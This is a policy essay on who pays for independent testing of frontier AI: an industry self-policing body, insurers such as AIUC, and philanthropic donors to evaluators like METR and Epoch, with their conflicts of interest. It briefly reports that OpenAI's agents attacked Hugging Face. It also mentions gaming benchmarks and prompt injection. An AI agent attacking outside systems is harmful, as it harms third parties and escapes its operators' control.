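The accord the White House announced on 29 September covers more companies than SAFA would. Its six corporate signatories include Meta and Nvidia, whose chief executives had opposed the federal regulator. Each company promised to work with external auditors and to have "robust internal controls" and a board committee that reads the auditors' reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The text adds that turning these steps into law may eventually make sense.

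Trump's defence of the accord resembles Rees's account of INPO. Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, quote him as saying that the companies would police one another because "their companies are at stake". He also called the accord "morally binding". But it gives Meta's engineers no way to inspect OpenAI, and The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) points out that it states no consequences for a company that ignores it. So far it has more in common with early Responsible Care than with INPO. One important difference is that the accord promises auditors from the start, while Responsible Care at first had no outside checks. However, each company apparently picks its own auditors.

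### The case for letting the industry do it

Supporters of an industry body make three main arguments. The first is that it can pay industry salaries and so hire some of the people who know how to test frontier models. Most of them work for the companies that build the models, and CAISI has struggled to recruit them. Hassabis wanted world-class technical experts to staff the new body for this reason.

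Speed is another advantage of industry bodies, because AI models improve faster than legislators can write rules for them. Illinois's compulsory audits will not begin until 2028, and several more generations of models will probably have appeared by then. A private board can change a benchmark in an afternoon. INPO's founders had it running within a year of Three Mile Island, although they were under pressure from a regulator.

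Finally, the companies would pay for the testing, at no cost to taxpayers. Kahn expects this to appeal to the White House, and suggests that a body modelled on FINRA might be the closest thing to regulation that the present administration would accept. If so, the alternative to SAFA is having no common standards, which makes SAFA's weaknesses look less serious.

Critics reply that the industry also gains from appearing to act. Nader Henein of the research company Gartner told the trade publication CIO that "self-regulation is not viable". According to 李's account of a report in The Information, someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum complained that companies and policymakers sometimes set up a new organisation to answer public concern, whether or not it solves the problem. The Forum's aims in 2023 included standards, but in 2026 three of its founders wanted another body to set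 them.

### Separating the money

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy accept that a body like FINRA could work for AI, but they think whether anyone trusts it will depend on its early design. Nguyen was the National Security Agency's chief AI officer, and Tabassi was the chief AI adviser at NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI. They published their critique in July, while the federal version was still under discussion, and most of it applies even more strongly to SAFA.

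Their first concern is independence, and they compare industry funding to the issuer-pays system in credit ratings. They also warn that an organisation with early access to every company's unreleased models would be one of the world's most attractive targets for spies. FINRA has never had to handle a finding that was itself a national security secret, but an AI evaluator soon would. Other governments may not accept an American industry's verdict. The public may not trust it either if the tests cover only "what companies and security agencies fear" and leave out jobs, privacy and inequality. The remaining difficulties are that companies now grant access one release at a time and that the science of measuring what models can do is immature.

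Their main remedy is to split the work into three parts and pay for each differently.

| Part | Who pays | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Standards for what counts as "safe" and "tested" | Neutral sources, with no money from AI companies | Independent of the industry |
| Shared testing tools | AI companies | An engineering body such as MLCommons, which runs common AI benchmarks |
| Evaluation of models | Not fully settled; company money would come with guaranteed access | Public-interest institutions, such as RAND for security and the Center for Democracy and Technology for civil rights |

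The companies would thus pay for equipment that every evaluator can use, without deciding what it should measure. This fits what large payers seem willing to fund, since a developer benefits from good testing tools whatever the results.

They would also require companies to commit money and access together for several years, so that neither could "be quietly withdrawn". Evaluators would publish unclassified ratings, give companies confidential findings and pass classified details to the government. Public-interest groups and allied governments would have reserved seats, with protected money for assessing effects on people's rights. Because models change quickly, the body would certify a company's methods and continuous monitoring instead of a single model on a particular date.

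Their ban on company money for standards is stricter than the evidence from Gujarat and the bond markets justifies. A compulsory fee like the PCAOB's could pay for standards without letting companies choose who judges them. But nobody can force an AI company to pay such a fee until Congress passes a law, so the ban is a reasonable precaution for now. It does leave standards to be funded by the payers who have been least generous. However, NIST already writes technical standards with public money, and writing them costs much less than testing models, so a government or a foundation could probably pay for them.

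### Whether three companies are enough

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic can afford SAFA. Suppose it cost $84 million a year, IFP's estimate for a CAISI that does everything the government has asked of it. An equal share would be $28 million, which OpenAI spends in about three hours at its third-quarter 2026 rate. If one company left, the other two could easily cover its share, but they could not replace its models, records and staff, so SAFA would no longer see the work of one of its three founding members.

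The larger expense is following the rules, which may mean delaying a product or rebuilding a security system. An invented example shows why that could cause trouble. Six similar developers each have a 2 per cent chance of a serious accident each year. An accident at any of them costs each of the six $10 billion through lost customers and hurried new laws. Following common rules costs a company $200 million a year and halves its own chance of an accident.

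| Companies following the rules | Chance that at least one has an accident | Average saving to every company, before costs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.4 per cent | $0 |
| Three | 8.7 per cent | About $270 million |
| All six | 5.9 per cent | About $560 million |

With three members, each is about $70 million better off than if nobody followed the rules. The three outsiders are each $270 million better off, because they get the same protection without paying for it. An outsider that joined would spend $200 million to reduce its own expected losses by only about $90 million, so it stays out. A member would gain by leaving for nearly the same reason, unless it expected its departure to end the arrangement. With only three members, that expectation is realistic and may keep them from leaving for a while.

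Companies outside the scheme would join if staying out carried a penalty worth a little more than $110 million a year. The penalty could be a fine, but large customers could also refuse to buy from nonmembers, or a government could allow only members' models on its own systems. INPO's members had reason to fear the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and brokers cannot do business without registering with FINRA.

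The example assumes that customers blame the whole industry for one company's accident. If they switched to a more careful rival instead, that rival would gain from the accident, and companies would have less reason to worry about one another's safety. The example also treats all six developers alike, but the companies that stay out may be the ones with the weakest precautions, so three careful members could reduce risk by less than the table shows.

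Outsiders would also benefit from SAFA without joining, which makes them harder to recruit. Meta could use its published standards, copy its testing methods and point to it when arguing that new laws are unnecessary. Sharing a testing method does no harm, but the benefit of careful security and release decisions may depend on the least careful developer. A developer of open models could publish one that does what SAFA's members have agreed to prevent, and nobody could recall it. Developers outside the United States would have even less reason to follow SAFA's standards. Hassabis's original plan would have covered them by making the tests a condition of selling in the United States, which a private body cannot do.

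A government regulator may still come to oversee SAFA. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in November California proposed measures including independent monitors inside AI companies and emergency shutdowns, and Trahan released a new version of the FRONTIER Act that would set a federal minimum for AI rules. If either became law, officials could require every large developer to meet SAFA's standards or stricter ones that the officials set. Officials would then need enough expertise to judge SAFA's standards, and someone other than SAFA's members would have to pay for it.

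## Insurers as funders of safety testing

A company outside SAFA would save little by preventing its own accidents, but an insurer pays for the accidents of many companies. A hospital might have one serious accident with a chatbot in ten years, while the insurer of a thousand hospitals could face a hundred such claims a year. If a test shows how to prevent these accidents, the insurer saves money on all its clients. Insurers have funded public safety research for this reason before, including crash tests that led carmakers to redesign their cars. Many insurers are instead preparing to stop covering AI risks.

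### When an insurer gains by paying

Suppose a research programme costs K and cuts the whole market's yearly claims by L. An insurer with market share s saves s·L a year, but only until competition forces premiums down to match the lower claims. If that takes T years, the insurer gains s·L·T and should pay when

s·L·T > K.

This is Olson's condition with market share in place of the payer's share of the benefit. Suppose the programme costs $50 million and cuts claims by $200 million a year, and premiums fall after one year. An insurer with 20 per cent of the market gains $40 million, which is less than the cost, so it doesn't pay. A pool of insurers with 70 per cent of the market gains $140 million, so it pays. Paying makes sense only with a market share of at least 25 per cent.

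How long premiums take to fall matters as much as market share. If they took two years, the insurer with 20 per cent of the market would gain $80 million and fund the testing by itself. Trout (2025) describes in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* how rivals shorten that period. Once one insurer has made its clients safer, another can offer those clients a lower premium without having paid for the improvement.

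A mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders, has less of this problem because its owners benefit when premiums fall. If the members of a mutual with 20 per cent of the market expected to stay for five years, the programme would be worth $200 million to them. Trout finds that nearly all the prominent cases of insurers reducing harm involve mutuals. One example is the nuclear operators' mutual, which insures only members of INPO. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance, and so has a stake in the subject, but the article also describes many cases in which insurers failed.

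### Boilers, wiring and cars

In 1865 a boiler explosion on the steamboat Sultana killed more than a thousand people. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company opened in Connecticut the next year. It sent inspectors to the boilers it insured, and later used their findings to write specifications for manufacturers. An owner who ignored the inspector could lose the insurance.

But owners could run boilers without insurance, and around 1900 roughly one American boiler a day was still exploding. In 1905 an explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people. The state then made boiler rules compulsory, and the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published a national code a few years later. Explosions became much rarer as more states adopted it. The company's inspections probably prevented many accidents, but their effect can't be separated from that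 of better steel and stricter laws. The people who wrote those laws could draw on its inspectors' decades of experience.

Underwriters Laboratories began in Chicago in 1894, when fire insurers paid an engineer, William Merrill, to test electrical equipment. Electric light was new, and insurers did not know which wires and switches would start fires. The laboratory published lists of products that had passed. Manufacturers wanted their products listed because insurers and local inspectors asked for approved equipment. Within about twenty years, manufacturers' fees were paying for the tests.

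The insurers had therefore funded a public good until it could support itself, but manufacturers then paid for the tests of their own products, as bond issuers pay for their own ratings. This probably worked better than bond ratings because insurers would have to pay for any fires and so had no reason to accept a worthless mark. As with boilers, nobody has a good estimate of how many fires the laboratory prevented.

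The best evidence comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). Associations representing about 80 per cent of the American car insurance market founded it in 1959, so in the example's terms it began as a pool with a very large share. The government was already crashing cars head-on into a full-width barrier. In 1995 the institute began a test in which only part of the car's front hit the barrier, as often happens when two cars collide. Many models did badly. The institute published the ratings, carmakers strengthened their designs, and within about a decade nearly all new models earned the top rating.

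The ratings also predicted deaths. In a 2005 study of real head-on collisions, the institute's researchers found that drivers of cars rated "good" were 74 per cent less likely to die than drivers of cars rated "poor", after allowing for the driver's age and sex and the car's weight. Under the institute's later side-impact test, drivers of cars rated "good" were 70 per cent less likely to die in crashes on the driver's side than drivers of cars rated "poor". The institute was judging its own tests, and cars rated "good" may differ from those rated "poor" in other ways, but the differences in the risk of death are large.

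Some carmakers also learned to pass the tests without making the whole car safer. In 2012 the institute added a test in which a narrow part of the front on the driver's side hits a barrier, and some carmakers responded by strengthening only that side. The institute later ran the same test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had earned a good rating on the driver's side, and only one did well enough to earn a good rating again. It then began rating the passenger's side too. AI developers can similarly train a model to do well on a known benchmark, so an insurer-funded laboratory for AI would have to keep paying for new tests.

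Car insurers also had little chance of avoiding the risk. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a 2026 report from the American think tank CSIS, notes that Massachusetts made car liability insurance compulsory in 1927 and that every other state except New Hampshire eventually followed. Crashes are frequent, mostly unrelated to one another and easy to trace to a particular car, whereas AI accidents have few of these features.

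### The argument over insurers as regulators

*Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), by Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue, makes the best-known case for relying on insurers to regulate safety. Regulating safety requires information about how people behave and what harm results, and they argue that insurers can often collect and use this information better than governments can. A condensed version from the Cato Institute adds that government regulators do not earn more for doing the job well. An insurer, by contrast, loses money if it misjudges a risk. Insurers can charge careful clients less, inspect clients, or refuse to cover them until they change.

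Such monitoring can work. Trout cites an American study of drivers who let their car insurers monitor them more closely in exchange for a possible discount. These drivers were already safer than others, and became 30 per cent safer.

Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz are among the main sceptics. Insurance makes people less careful because someone else will pay for the damage, an effect economists call moral hazard. Much of what insurers do, such as making clients pay the first part of each loss, restores some of the lost care. Abraham and Schwarcz don't count this as regulation, which they think would require insurers to make clients safer than they would have been without insurance.

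Evidence on pollution suggests that insurers might fund safety testing when a single claim could be enormous, since inspecting a client is then more worthwhile. According to Trout, insurance against small, frequent pollution sometimes made companies less careful and at best helped slightly, but insurance against oil spills and leaking storage tanks seems to have reduced harm.

Insurers often compare AI insurance to cyber insurance, which began in the late 1990s and took about twenty years to mature. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, conclude that cyber insurance did little to make clients more secure. Insurers usually assessed a company with a long questionnaire, which could show that the company used encryption but often not whether it had set it up properly. They based most premiums on the company's revenue or industry, so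 a client that spent more on security saved little on premiums. An insurer that inspected clients more thoroughly might have lost them to a rival that asked fewer questions.

The insurers' own records were not much help either. When a client suffered an attack, the lawyers the insurer supplied sometimes didn't want investigators to record which protections had been in place, because opponents could use the information in court. In 2019 and 2020 insurers failed to foresee a surge in ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment. They then doubled or tripled many premiums. CSIS adds that insurers arguably helped finance the criminals by reimbursing ransoms.

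Tech Policy Press is more favorable to insurers, crediting them with making it standard to require a second proof of identity at login (multi-factor authentication). Both accounts may be right, because an insurer can demand one simple protection without being able to judge a company's security as a whole. An AI insurer could likewise require protection against prompt injection, in which hidden text causes a model to follow an attacker's instructions. But Schwarcz and Wolff point out that there is even less agreement about which safeguards work for AI than there was for computer security.

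### The retreat from AI in 2026

Most business insurance policies were written before companies used generative AI and do not mention it. If a chatbot harms a customer, an ordinary liability policy may therefore have to pay, although the insurer never charged for that risk. Insurers call this "silent AI". *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) reports that the organisation that writes standard policy wording for American insurers introduced optional exclusions in January 2026. One removes cover for injury and damage "arising out of" generative AI, which it defines broadly enough to include most systems that produce text, images or code. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) quotes a lawyer who says the standard wordings set off an "AI exclusion boom".

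More than 60 insurers asked to use AI exclusions in 2026, according to CSIS, and state regulators had approved more than 80 per cent of such requests by April. One insurer, W.R. Berkley, proposed excluding any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a client could lose cover because of an allegation alone. In July the standards organisation confirmed that it was also drafting exclusions for AI agents.

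Many of these insurers may never use the exclusions. AIG obtained permission to use them but says it has no current plans to. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that most insurers' policies still did not mention AI in September, which leaves clients to find out in a dispute whether they are covered. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) reports a warning from the head of the insurance broker Marsh that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty".

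An insurer that excludes AI from its policies has no AI claims to reduce, so L in the condition above is zero and the insurer has no financial reason to fund a test. Boiler and car insurers paid for safety because they covered the risk.

### Specialist insurers and AIUC-1

A few companies, however, insure AI or plan to. Munich Re, a large German insurer, agrees a target accuracy with the client and pays if the AI system falls below it. Armilla covers losses from false or poor output, up to $25 million per client. Harbor, a startup that raised $10 million in October, wants to monitor every AI agent a company runs, block harmful actions and insure the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026).

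AIUC, Trout's employer, has gone furthest in combining insurance with testing. It wrote a standard for AI agents called AIUC-1, tests products against it and offers cover of up to $50 million. According to Insurance Journal (2025), the audit results determine whether a company can get cover and how much it costs. In an interview with Fortune (2025), Rune Kvist, who runs AIUC, compared this to the discount a driver gets for having airbags.

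The standard has six parts: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and societal risks, according to GRC Engineer's *AIUC-1* (2026). Testers run thousands of simulated attacks and difficult requests. ElevenLabs, an AIUC client that makes AI voice agents, says its product went through 5,835 tests in 14 categories, including tests of whether it invented facts. An audit like this is more demanding than a cyber insurer's questionnaire, because someone other than the client observes what the product does.

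The client applies for the audit, and AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificate and sells the insurance. Zack Korman, a critic, argues that this creates conflicts of interest at every step. AIUC's founders reply that AIUC itself would bear the losses on a badly tested product, which gives it a reason to test carefully that a bond-rating agency lacks. AIUC provides the cover through Lloyd's of London, a market where many firms put up the money, so the strength of that reply depends on how much of each loss AIUC bears.

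AIUC also has close ties to the rest of the AI evaluation field. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, by Trout, Dattani and Kvist, discloses that Rajiv Dattani, a co-founder of AIUC, sits on METR's board and used to be its chief operating officer, and that Kvist used to work at Anthropic. These links bring expertise to a field that is short of it, but they also mean some of the same people lead or oversee evaluators that are supposed to check one another.

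The AI insurance market is still small. Insurers have published little about their total AI premiums, but these can be estimated roughly from prices. Trout reports that technology companies typically pay between 0.3 and 3 per cent of a policy's limit each year for cover against professional mistakes. At those rates, a hundred AI policies with limits of $50 million would bring in between $15 million and $150 million a year, most of which would have to go on claims and running costs. If insurers spent 1 per cent of the total on shared research, they would raise at most $1.5 million, less than a sixth of CAISI's appropriation.

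There is little sign of an AI equivalent of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. In July 2026, *Underwriting the Agent Economy* proposed that insurers form or support one to study risks that could affect many clients and develop shared ways of making AI agents safe. It also suggested a common scale for rating agents, modelled on the one insurers use to grade towns' fire protection. The industry has paid for some public research on AI, but mainly about its own market. The Geneva Association, the insurers' international think tank, surveyed 600 corporate insurance buyers in 2025 and found that more than 90 per cent wanted cover for AI risks, and over two-thirds would pay at least 10 per cent more for it. Such surveys help insurers decide what to sell, but they don't help a hospital work out which model is safe.

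### What blocks insurers from paying

Insurers have few past claims from which to estimate future ones. The Geneva Association found that generative AI failed three of the nine standard tests of whether private insurers can cover a risk and had serious difficulty with five more. It failed one test because insurers know far less than their clients about how the clients use AI. Most answers to a 2025 survey of the Lloyd's market rested on opinion instead of data, according to its organisers. Known AI-related losses range from the 812 Canadian dollars an airline had to pay after its chatbot misinformed a passenger to the $1.5 billion Anthropic agreed to pay in a copyright settlement.

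Insurers therefore need public oversight before they can contribute much to it. Schwarcz and Wolff want governments to make companies report AI incidents, and think cyber insurance would be stronger today if such reporting had begun twenty years ago. The audits that Illinois will require from 2028 could also help if insurers can see the results. Restricted releases make it harder for insurers to assess risk. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re complained in June that insurers could not judge models such as Mythos because they had no access.

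Even with better data, AI losses might strike many clients at once, which would be very expensive for an insurer. In an invented example, an insurer has 1,000 clients, each with a 1 per cent chance a year of a $10 million loss.

| | Each client's accident is unrelated to the others | All clients use one model, and it fails for everyone at once |
|---|---|---|
| Average claims per year | $100 million | $100 million |
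| A typical year | About 10 claims | No claims |
| A one-in-a-hundred year | About 18 claims, $180 million | 1,000 claims, $10 billion |

The average is the same, but the second insurer needs more than fifty times as much money in reserve to survive a bad year. Kevin Kalinich, an executive at the insurance broker Aon, told the Financial Times that insurers can't afford a mistake by one AI provider that causes "1,000 or 10,000 losses". Shared dependence also makes testing more valuable, because repairing one model would protect all 1,000 clients. An insurer that kept this risk would have a strong reason to pay for the test, but many insurers leave the market because of the risk.

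Some possible accidents would be too expensive for any insurer to cover. Trout estimates that commercial insurers could cover at most about $20 billion for one liability, and a serious attack on a power grid could cost far more. OpenAI reportedly has cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, little more than its average daily costs in the third quarter. An insurer also has no financial reason to prevent losses above its policy limit. If a policy pays at most $50 million, the insurer loses the same amount whether the accident costs $50 million or $50 billion.

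The insurer also pays only if someone is legally responsible. In the United States and Europe, it is often unclear whether the developer of a model or the business using it is responsible. OpenAI's standard contract limits what it owes a business customer to the fees paid over the previous twelve months, with an exception for some copyright claims. Much of the loss therefore falls on the customer and its insurer, neither of which can inspect how OpenAI trained the model. Brundage and colleagues expect clearer insurance terms to help, because businesses that knew they lacked cover would prefer audited models, which would give developers a reason to seek audits.

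### Compulsory insurance for frontier developers

Yoshua Bengio has called for governments to make AI companies buy liability insurance, as nuclear operators must. Trout supports a narrow version in which only the few most advanced developers would have to buy insurance, for named catastrophes, with coverage limits of about $2 billion or more. They could not use a captive, an insurance company that a business owns to insure only itself, because a captive would share its parent's optimism about the risk. Trout expects ordinary insurers to refuse cover on this scale, so the developers would have to form a mutual. If they did not, the government could force insurers to cover them jointly.

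Either body would probably cover every frontier developer. In the first example its share would be 100 per cent, so it would gain the full $200 million from research costing $50 million. It could also afford to employ specialists to study these dangers full-time. Nuclear power offers some support, since the insurers that cover American plants regularly inspect them and base premiums partly on what they find.

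However, developers would vote on the board of their own mutual, which brings back the problem of an industry body that its largest members control. Trout also warns that a single insurer covering every developer could save money by keeping common practice in the industry undemanding. In a negligence case, a court usually compares a company's conduct with common practice, so clients who met a low standard would rarely lose. Trout therefore favours strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was as careful as its rivals. Any of this would require a new law, so governments would still have to create the demand even if insurers provided the expertise.

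### The harms insurers want to prevent

An insurer gains from preventing losses that its policies cover and that someone can trace to a client. The Geneva Association compared 14 AI risks with eight common types of business insurance and found that cover was available in only 13 of the 112 combinations and limited in another nine. The available cover included physical injury and damage, breaches of private data, and discrimination by AI hiring tools, so insurers have the most reason to fund tests in these areas.

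Suppose the pool with 70 per cent of the market can choose between two studies that cost $50 million each. The first prevents $200 million of insured claims, so the pool saves $140 million and pays for the study. The second prevents $2 billion of harm to society, but only $20 million of that would have become insurance claims. The pool would save only $14 million, so it would refuse, even though the second study is worth ten times as much to society.

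Many of the harms that worry Kulveit and colleagues are of the second kind. If AI gradually made governments less dependent on their citizens, no citizen could claim compensation from an insurer for lost influence. A worker whom a hiring tool rejected because of her race might have a claim, but a town that lost half its office jobs to AI probably would not. AIUC-1 includes societal risks, so an insurer's standard can cover more than its policies do. An insurer would still find it hard to justify spending much on research that did not reduce its claims. The Institute for Law & AI points out that legal liability is also a poor way to pay for safety research, because other companies can use the results for free.

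Liability insurers can also save money by helping a client avoid blame, for instance by putting lawyers in charge of an investigation so that its findings stay confidential. This may cost the insurer less than preventing the next accident, but it makes oversight worse, because the public learns less than if the client had investigated without a lawyer. A law requiring companies to report accidents would limit this harm and give insurers the claims data they lack.

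## Evaluation nonprofits and their few donors

An insurer pays to prevent losses it would otherwise have to cover, but a wealthy donor who cares enough about keeping AI under control may pay for a test whose benefits go entirely to other people. Much of the independent evaluation of AI depends on a small number of such donors, some of whom own shares in the companies that the evaluators examine.

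### Why a donor pays alone

Olson's condition requires the payer's own gain to exceed the cost, but that gain need not be money. A donor's gain is the most they would give up to have the oversight exist. Someone who would give $200 million to make an AI disaster less likely will pay for a $50 million testing programme even if nobody else contributes.

Many large donors have already decided to give their fortunes away, so a $50 million grant for AI oversight only takes money from other causes, such as malaria nets. They will fund oversight as long as they think it does more good per dollar than the best alternative, even if no one else contributes. But they may stop if they are persuaded that malaria nets would do more good.

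Donors who think this way respond to each other's gifts much as the ten organisations in the invented example did. Many of them belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money where it will do the most good. In 2024 METR won a grant from the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED, to develop tests of whether AI systems can act as autonomous agents (METR, *New Support Through The Audacious Project*, 2024). When METR's founder, Barnes, later appealed for donations on a forum for effective altruists, one reader gave crowding out as a reason not to donate. The reader wrote that METR did great work but was probably not the best choice for individual donors in the movement, partly because the grant suggested it could raise money elsewhere.

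### Who pays the evaluators

Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks trends in AI and builds benchmarks, discloses its funding in unusual detail. Its page *Our funding* lists donations of $70,000 or more, with dates, since June 2022. Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until 2025) gave about $47.8 million of the $50.1 million listed, or 96 per cent. Most of Coefficient's money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, through their foundation, Good Ventures. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mainly distributes Tallinn's money, together gave $1.2 million. The list omits the amount of one gift from Schmidt Sciences.

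Other evaluators publish less about the sums they receive.

| Organisation | Amounts on record | Known sources |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | $50.1 million in larger gifts, June 2022 to October 2026 | Coefficient Giving (96 per cent); also paid work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI |
| METR | Donors named without amounts | Foundations, individuals, pooled funds, UK AISI; a small contract with the European AI Office |
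| Apollo Research | Rules on payment published | Clients, usually at market rates |
| AVERI | $7.5 million raised of $13 million sought, January 2026 | A former head of Y Combinator, AIUC and people inside AI companies, among others |
| Redwood Research | One grant of $36 million, reported in September 2026 | Coefficient Giving |

METR names more than a dozen donors, including the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and people at the trading firm Jane Street. The variety suggests METR could survive losing one donor more easily than Epoch could. But without amounts, readers can't rule out that one donor supplies most of the money.

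Apollo Research (2026), formerly a nonprofit project, announced in January that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a business committed to a public purpose as well as to profit. It expected more demand for its tests than a nonprofit could meet, and it has set up a team to sell tools for monitoring AI agents. Clients usually pay for its evaluations, so it is closer to a bond-rating agency than METR is.

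Miles Brundage, who led the work on *Frontier AI Auditing*, runs the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). The Decoder reports AVERI's fundraising total and some of its donors. One donor, the insurer AIUC, would profit if audits became standard.

A single foundation can outspend a government in this field. Coefficient's grant to Epoch in October 2026 was $22.7 million, more than twice CAISI's yearly appropriation, and its grant to Redwood was more than three times that appropriation, though both grants may cover several years.

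Coefficient's share of all philanthropic spending on AI safety is harder to establish. Longterm Wiki, a reference site written largely by AI, puts it at about 60 per cent of outside funding and counts $336 million in grants since 2014. The site says this is 12 per cent of what Moskovitz and Tuna have given away, but it also puts their total giving at more than $4 billion, which would make the share about 8 per cent. These figures probably come from different years, and the $336 million is likely out of date. Tallinn, another very large donor, says his donations funded $51 million of grants in 2024, though not all of it was for AI.

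### The collapse of FTX

The field has already lost one of its largest donors. Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, launched the FTX Future Fund in February 2022 to pay for work on the long-term future, including AI safety. The fund planned to give away at least $100 million that year and had committed about $160 million by September. In early November, customers rushed to withdraw their money from FTX, which could not repay them. The fund's staff resigned on 10 November, warning that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its grants, and FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day.

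Some grantees had hired people or signed leases expecting money that the fund had promised but could no longer pay. Grantees that had already been paid could not safely spend the money, because a bankruptcy court can sometimes order the return of gifts made shortly before a collapse. The Alignment Research Center, where METR began as an internal team, said it would return $1.25 million because it believed the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors. The Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, had received about $6.5 million, and FTX's new managers were still demanding information about the money in 2023.

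Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient, invited applications from stranded grantees but paused most new funding commitments for work on the long-term future while it decided how much more selective to be. Its main donors' fortune came from Facebook, whose parent company, Meta, lost almost two-thirds of its market value in 2022. The Survival and Flourishing Fund offered faster decisions on urgent requests.

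The donor best placed to replace FTX became poorer in the same year that FTX collapsed. The main donors to AI oversight made their money in technology and cryptocurrency, so one bad year in those markets can reduce all their budgets at once.

Coefficient has since given far more to some evaluators. Its grants to Epoch rose from $2 million in 2022 to $26 million in 2026. The grants made Epoch much larger, but Epoch would lose nearly all its large donations if Coefficient stopped funding it. Other donors would probably fill only part of the gap, as happened when household surveys and measles laboratories lost American funding.

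### What the donors choose to fund

Unlike an AI developer, a donor with no stake in the company may want evaluators to find its mistakes. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood to investigate. Stan (2026) points out in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Redwood could take part because a foundation already supported it.

Provision bias among donors affects which subjects get studied more than which companies. METR concentrates on loss of control over AI agents, and Apollo exists to reduce "extreme risks". Effective altruists often favour such work because so many lives are at stake. With about eight billion people alive, reducing the chance that everyone dies by one in a million saves 8,000 lives on average. By that reckoning, it is better than a study of chatbots that would almost certainly save a hundred teenagers. But nobody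 can measure such a small change in the risk of extinction, so the ranking depends on a guess.

Some of the money does go to more ordinary questions. Coefficient gave Epoch $2.7 million to track data centres, and Epoch has studied AI's demand for electricity. Transluce has announced an evaluation related to mental health. But donors don't have to pay for measurements of AI's effects on jobs or on people's influence over government, and nobody can vote them out if they don't.

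It is also hard to tell whether donors shape the evaluators' agenda or choose evaluators who already share their concerns. Either way, someone worried about extinction is more likely to find a funder than someone equally able who wants to study how officials use AI to refuse benefits.

### Donors who own AI shares

Many donors who fear AI also invested in it early. Tallinn backed DeepMind and led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Moskovitz also invested in that round. Both had reasons besides profit, since Anthropic presented itself as the company that would take safety most seriously. But because of these investments, some of the money for checking AI companies grows when those companies do well.

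Suppose a foundation owns $5 billion of shares in a developer and gives $50 million a year to evaluators. If a critical report lowers the share price by 5 per cent, the foundation loses $250 million, or five years of grants. A foundation that cares mainly about safety may accept the loss. But its evaluators can do the same calculation and may worry about their next grant, even if the foundation never mentions the loss.

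KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that Anthropic was valued at $1.5 trillion when it began selling shares to the public in November 2026. Its seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity, and the company has promised 5 per cent of its shares to a new public benefit fund. Anthropic has also matched early employees' gifts at three to one, according to Bradley Olson's *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (2026). Altogether, about a fifth of the company's shares are meant for public benefit, worth roughly $300 billion at that valuation.

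Little of this money may go to independent evaluation. Anthropic says its safety research will mostly stay inside the company and that the fund is for other kinds of giving. It mentions AI's effects on work as one possible use and has separately committed $200 million to that subject. If the fund paid for independent studies of how AI affects jobs, it would help with a problem most AI safety donors have neglected.

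The fund will be a limited liability company owned entirely by Anthropic. Unlike an ordinary American foundation, it will not have to spend a minimum share of its assets each year or file public tax returns. Sarah Wolfolds, who studies nonprofits at Cornell, says in The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026) that decisions will stay with Anthropic and that "transparency is voluntary". Anthropic has promised to report on the fund's activities and not to use its shares for lobbying or political gifts.

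The OpenAI Foundation has an even closer tie to an AI company. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the foundation held a 26 per cent stake, worth about $130 billion, and it appoints the company's board. It then announced that it would spend $25 billion on health and on "AI resilience", or helping society withstand the dangers of AI. The second purpose could include outside evaluation, but an evaluator that accepted the money and examined OpenAI would be judging a company that its donor controls.

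Stan argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies now depends on those companies' stock-market value. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, but only if both Anthropic and OpenAI go public. If a serious accident then lowered their share prices, donors could have less to give just when investigators were most needed.

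There is still a case for keeping some AI shares. Epoch invests part of its reserves in AI and chip companies so that it will have more money if AI advances quickly, when it expects its work to matter most. These investments would let it afford to study a boom, but would not protect it from a crash that followed an accident. A donor who sold shares gradually and set the proceeds aside for evaluators would reduce both the risk from a crash and the conflict of interest.

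### Bak-Coleman's critique

The AI Evaluator Forum says that companies should use evaluators who are "meaningfully independent". In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (November 2026), Bak-Coleman argued that many of the Forum's own twelve members do not meet that description, because billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities that support the companies' evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators.

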